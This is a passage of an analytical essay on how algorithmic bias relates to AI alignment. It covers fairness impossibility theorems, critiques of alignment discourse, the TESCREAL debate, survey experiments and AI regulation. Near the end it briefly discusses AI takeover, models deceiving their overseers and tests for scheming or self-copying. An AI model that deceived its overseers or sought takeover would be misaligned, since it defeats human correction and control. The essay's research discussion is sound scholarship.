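### Is there a correct objective to miss?

In the COMPAS dispute, people wanted kinds of equality that no tool could provide at the same time. The formula behind that conclusion comes from Alexandra Chouldechova (2017). Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the care-management study, had proved a related result for tools that give scores in 2016, with Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan.

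Kleinberg and colleagues consider a tool that gives each person a score between 0 and 1. They want the scores to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 go on to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. They also want people who reoffend to get the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to get the same average score, *x*. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so

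*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *p* differs between the groups, so does *p* / (1 − *p*), and the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. So the tool has to be perfect or the groups have to reoffend at equal rates.

Chouldechova's version concerns a tool that simply flags people as high-risk. Suppose it flags 80% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and that 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

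| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 200 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 750 (6.7%) |

People the tool flags reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. A court could equalise these error rates by flagging 100 more people in Group B who would not reoffend. That would help nobody in Group A, and only 57% of the people flagged in Group B would then reoffend.

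Defenders of the alignment view can reply that people can choose a trade-off openly. Once a court has decided which errors matter most, engineers can build the tool to follow that decision and others can check whether they succeeded. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, treated conflicts of this general kind as part of alignment in a 2018 paper on impossibility theorems. His theorems concern the welfare of whole populations rather than error rates. He concluded that systems making grave decisions should represent uncertainty about which objective is right, rather than have a single fixed objective.

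Großmann (2026) is less hopeful in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and gives debiasing as an example. A well-known method removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a language model's word representations but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". Someone has to judge which association is a stereotype and which is part of the word's meaning, and engineering cannot supply that judgment.

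Choosing openly is also difficult because people often don't know what they would choose until they see the options. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes this point from Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who argued in 1959 that administrators compare particular policies, and learn from the comparison how much of one value they would give up for another, rather than ranking their values first and then picking policies to match. A machine-learning system needs the ranking first, so the decision can fall to the engineers, who may choose whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan argues that the move to algorithms in organ transplants favoured total benefit over other moral considerations without much public debate.

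The impossibility results don't apply to every case of bias. The algorithm meant to find the sickest patients predicted cost instead, which was a mistake under any of these definitions of fairness, and a better target was available.

### A question drawn too narrowly

The conflict Kleinberg and Chouldechova identified disappears if the two groups reoffend at the same rate. In "Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness" (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because researchers consider one decision in isolation. A government could instead reduce the inequalities that make the rates differ, or make a high score less harmful to the person who receives it. The equation would still hold, but a court's choice between the two sides of the trade-off would matter less.

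Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, reaches a similar view out of disappointment with the field. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Locking people up for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race, and a defendant may have no way to challenge a score. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

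Asking only whether hiring software is biased can protect a bad product. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the tools predict who will do the job well. Journalists found that one video-interview product gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf. A tool like that could treat every group equally and still be worthless. Narayanan calls the effort to make it fair "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool itself already covers up a broken hiring process.

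Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, makes the point by updating Iris Marion Young's story about Sandy. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, faces eviction after a technology company moves to her city and drives up rents. Under public pressure, the company offers residents loans through an algorithm that satisfies a standard measure of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but she still can't afford to live there and now probably has a debt she can't repay.

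These criticisms apply to fairness research at least as much as to alignment, and Narayanan qualifies them. He credits public pressure over bias with real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. Many scholars assert that small repairs delay deeper reform, but he notes that this is hard to test. He also thinks that researchers have avoided trying to persuade the public. He thinks democratic politics should settle how far Amazon goes to correct for segregation when it chooses where to offer same-day delivery, and that no definition of fairness will settle it.

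### Widening alignment to include power

One response to the complaint that alignment leaves out power is to make power part of the definition of alignment. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. When the agent is an AI system, the delegation can go wrong along three axes. On the objectives axis, the system's formal goal differs from the real one. On the information axis, people can't see or check what the system is doing. On the principals axis, which concerns whose goals count, the system serves one group at another's expense, and this can happen even when it does well on the other two.

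The care-management algorithm had problems on all three axes. It predicted cost instead of need, few outsiders could inspect it, and the patients it ranked had no part in choosing its target. Promise would fail mainly on the principals axis. LaCroix's own example is predictive policing, where software sends officers to places with many past arrests. Arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime, so more patrols produce more arrests, which justify more patrols. LaCroix quotes Benjamin's name for such software, a "crime production algorithm", and adds that the communities most affected have the least chance to correct it.

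LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it, rather than simply whether it is aligned. This largely answers the charge that talk of alignment must hide unequal power. But most people who use the word may not mean what LaCroix means by it, and developers who use it in Christiano's narrower sense plainly don't.

The wider meaning of "misalignment" also has a drawback. Großmann warns that if any harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. LaCroix reduces this problem by requiring a named principal for every verdict. But he also holds that measuring how misaligned a system is becomes impossible in principle when its goals are sufficiently complex, which leaves institutions to argue about it case by case. Benjamin could reasonably ask what calling a biased system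 misaligned then adds to calling it unjust.

### Whose idea of justice?

The other challenge is to the critics' own premises. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that when a guideline or a campaign calls an algorithm biased, it demands that someone change the algorithm. They think such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it. They believe common accounts of algorithmic bias fail this test because those accounts assume that inequality is wrong in itself and that any action that adds to an unjust situation is wrong.

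Their main example is screening for diabetic eye disease. Trained staff catch 90% of serious cases in every ethnic group, while an algorithm catches 97% in one group and 100% in the others. Every group does better than before, but a gap has opened between them. An egalitarian will say that at least one thing is wrong with the algorithm, while someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone may find nothing wrong. If the algorithm caught only 89% in the first group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and theories of justice from egalitarian to libertarian would all condemn it.

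In a second version, the minority group already misses many screenings because discrimination has pushed its members into insecure work. The algorithm refers more of them to specialists than before, yet their share of all referrals falls from 7.3% to 7.1%. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a diagnostic tool, or the doctor who uses it, is responsible for repairing the job market. They point out that Young accepted that people can contribute to structural injustice without doing wrong.

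Their standard is hard for a complaint to meet. They acknowledge that when reasonable theories of justice disagree, the least demanding one prevails. A critic such as Benjamin could answer that a hospital or a police force also exercises power when it adopts an algorithm, and that it seems odd to require more justification from the people who complain than from the institution. Still, Muralidharan and colleagues identify a real gap in the structural argument, because tracing a disparity to past injustice doesn't by itself show who has acted wrongly now.

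The care-management algorithm would probably count as biased under their test more easily than the eye-screening one. It moved places in a programme for the sickest patients to people who were less sick, and even people who aren't egalitarians could object to that. But the objection almost everyone could accept is that the algorithm failed at its announced purpose, which is the complaint Christian's side makes.

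## How the choice of description affects attention, politics and law

Besides their philosophical objections, critics of alignment research argue that warnings about future AI draw attention, money and political access away from people whom existing systems already harm. If they are right, treating bias as a small part of the alignment problem would leave it to a field focused on other problems.

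### From "distraction" to "hype"

In a June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called the fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination by software that sorts and scores people. She added that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might well be the biggest threat. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that such fears were distracting researchers in particular. Crawford and five co-authors also wrote the first AI Now report that year, for a White House series on the future of AI. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute.

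The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Present harms come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", according to the summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the site of DAIR, Gebru's research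 institute. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Calling extinction warnings hype goes further than calling them a distraction, because it implies that they help to sell the product. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that describing AI as all-powerful attracts investment, encourages an arms race with China and reduces the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The institute also argued that the models were much weaker than their makers claimed. That claim has become much less convincing as the models have improved, but the question of who gains from the warnings doesn't depend on it.

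### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres described the history behind the complaint in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and extropians and cosmists hope to fill space with new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

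Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres hold that the other movements in the bundle are closely connected to it, share many of its members and keep some eugenic attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given the movements tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres think this money has driven much of the work on AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups most, through their outputs and environmental damage, while the companies that build them can present themselves as safety organisations. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

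Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but denies that it names one ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives that AI could save. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, so the objection counts more against Torres's popular essays, Brennan's main target.

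Brennan also thinks the disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they hold a philosophy about the far future. This seems right, and where a belief came from can't show whether it is false. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on any link to eugenics. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast systems built for a specific application, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with undefined systems that nobody can properly test for safety. Someone worried about extinction could accept this argument too.

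Longtermism matters to the dispute because of its arithmetic. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future and that a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is

10⁻⁶ × 10¹³ = 10⁷,

or ten million lives, far more than any repair to a hospital algorithm could save. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that anyone who reasons like this will always rank present harms second. They add that the probabilities are only personal guesses, and that rights and dignity don't fit into the sum.

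Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally think the danger is near and fairly likely, so their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Brennan also notes that large effective altruist funders split their money between present and future people instead of giving it all to whichever cause ranks highest in the calculation. Whether longtermists crowd out other concerns therefore depends on how they use their money and influence, not on their theory alone.

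### Testing the claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in three preregistered online experiments. They ran these between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five news items about either existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

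The existential items made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The only result supporting the distraction claim came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, as they had registered 69 hypotheses. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

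*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, which says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Five short news items are little exposure compared with years of coverage. The main outcomes were also ratings, and a person can rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Crawford and Calo were talking about researchers, and Müller and Spielkamp about funders and senators, so a survey of the public cannot show what those people did.

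Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They are advising campaigners who want more regulation of AI.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author,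 compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other numbers make the split look less severe. They classed 51% of these repeat authors as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists, although a single matching keyword is a low bar. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

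Two fields can be separate without one taking anything from the other. The sample contained 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so ethics doesn't appear to have been displaced. However, two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences, so the sample may overstate ethics' share of research. A proper test would compare the grants, jobs or officials' time that bias research received with what it would have received if nobody had worried about extinction.

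Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk have money and political access, but not that bias researchers would otherwise have had them, since some of those donors might have given nothing to AI research.

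### Where governments put bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution dropping its focus on bias while continuing to study catastrophic risk. When the government launched it in November 2023, it said the institute would cover risks ranging from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It still studies whether people could lose control of advanced systems. But this is weak evidence that fear of extinction caused the change, because ministers justified it by citing national security and crime, and British equality law still covers discrimination by software.

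The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both algorithmic bias and misalignment but mostly regulates them separately. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, require developers to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Other rules require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". The Act's preamble mentions both discrimination and loss of control among the dangers of such models. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules is narrower, and the only risks its signatories must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

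Vague use of the word "alignment" can mislead officials and buyers. The Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues point out that its provisions on auditing don't distinguish between the word's different meanings. An official worried about racial bias might order an alignment audit and get a test of whether a model can copy itself, or the reverse. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values". They also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives based on the company's claim that the models were aligned with human values, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. A buyer who accepts such a claim may assume it covers discrimination.

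The law Colorado passed in May 2024 came closest to the critics' view. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about work, loans, housing, health care and other services. The definition covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so nobody had to prove intent. In August 2025, after talks on a narrower version failed, the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. In both places, the duties concerning discrimination met strong resistance before they took effect.

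California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers a different kind of harm. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's similar law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law would cover the care-management algorithm, no matter how many sick patients it passed over, because it is not a frontier model and its harm is spread over thousands of separate decisions.

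Yet California has also applied its employment discrimination rules to automated hiring systems since October 2025, and New York City has enforced a bias audit requirement for hiring tools since 2023. Their legislators and regulators addressed the two subjects separately without giving up either. Some federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them.

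### The conservative critique

In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write this requirement into contracts. The order reverses the accusation of bias, since its main example of a slant is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

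The argument behind it is that a difference in a model's output may reflect a difference in the world, in which case training it away makes the model less truthful for the sake of an idea of justice that many citizens reject. Conservatives often cite Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. In a second order, in December 2025, Trump similarly warned that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. Colorado had also exempted systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Someone who defines discrimination as treating people differently by race would see that exemption as permitting it.

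Some evidence supports this view. Gao, Jiang and Yan, like Karvonen and Marks, found that recent models favoured Black job applicants. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 24 conversational models a series of political questionnaires, and most of the models scored left of centre. Anthropic and OpenAI now test their models for political even-handedness, so they evidently accept that a slant is possible.

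The argument is much weaker against the repair to the care-management algorithm. Ranking patients by illness instead of cost identified the sick more accurately, which narrowed the racial gap. Gemini's inaccurate pictures were misalignment in the narrow sense, because Google hadn't wanted them either. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

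Neutrality is hardest to define where fairness measures conflict, as they do for COMPAS. A court that leaves the unequal error rates alone also makes a choice. An official who classes systemic racism as ideology takes a side in the argument between Benjamin and her opponents. Colorado's legislators also took a side when they exempted efforts to redress past discrimination. Jha and colleagues put complaints about "woke biases" and complaints about oppression under the same meaning of alignment. Both sides judge a system by an outside moral standard, but they disagree about what that standard should be.

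### Proposals to join the two concerns

In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a way to connect bias with existential risk. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken institutions and trust. A shock that society could otherwise have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

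Müller and Spielkamp, who are critics of longtermism, describe a similar chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy can't coordinate, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability of either route.

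The accumulative argument gives someone who cares only about humanity's survival an indirect reason to care about bias. If a biased score wronged a few thousand patients and left democracy intact, it would matter little under that argument, but Benjamin would object to it just as strongly. She would also distrust the focus on humanity's survival. She remarks in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) that many communities have already lived through the end of their world.

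People may be able to form political alliances without agreeing on a theory. At the same event, in May 2026, the civil-rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer asked that any federal AI standard include civil-rights protections and leave states free to pass their own laws. She also wanted bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which many people worried about AI catastrophe could support. Benjamin was encouraged by campaigns against data centres, which have brought together rural White and urban Black communities.

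Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and ethics researchers to work together. They propose benchmarks that require a model to treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. They also want conferences to create joint tracks, with co-authors from technical and social fields and reviewers from both safety and ethics. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internals could help audit models for bias, and ethics researchers' methods for involving affected people could help decide which values a model should follow.

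Jha and colleagues call these proposals "premature". They argue that a study of who works with whom can't show whether the two camps' aims are compatible, and they recommend separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment. A model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, which helps society. But the same improvement makes it more competent, and people who fear an AI takeover may worry that it could deceive its overseers more effectively.

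They accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves both camps. Their examples of direct conflict mostly concern general competence. For demographic bias, the clearest conflict they describe is over what auditors should test. They suggest measuring how often models that come to invent fewer facts also become more capable of scheming. Researchers could do the same for bias by removing it from a model, as Karvonen and Marks did, and checking whether the model became better or worse at deceiving its overseers.
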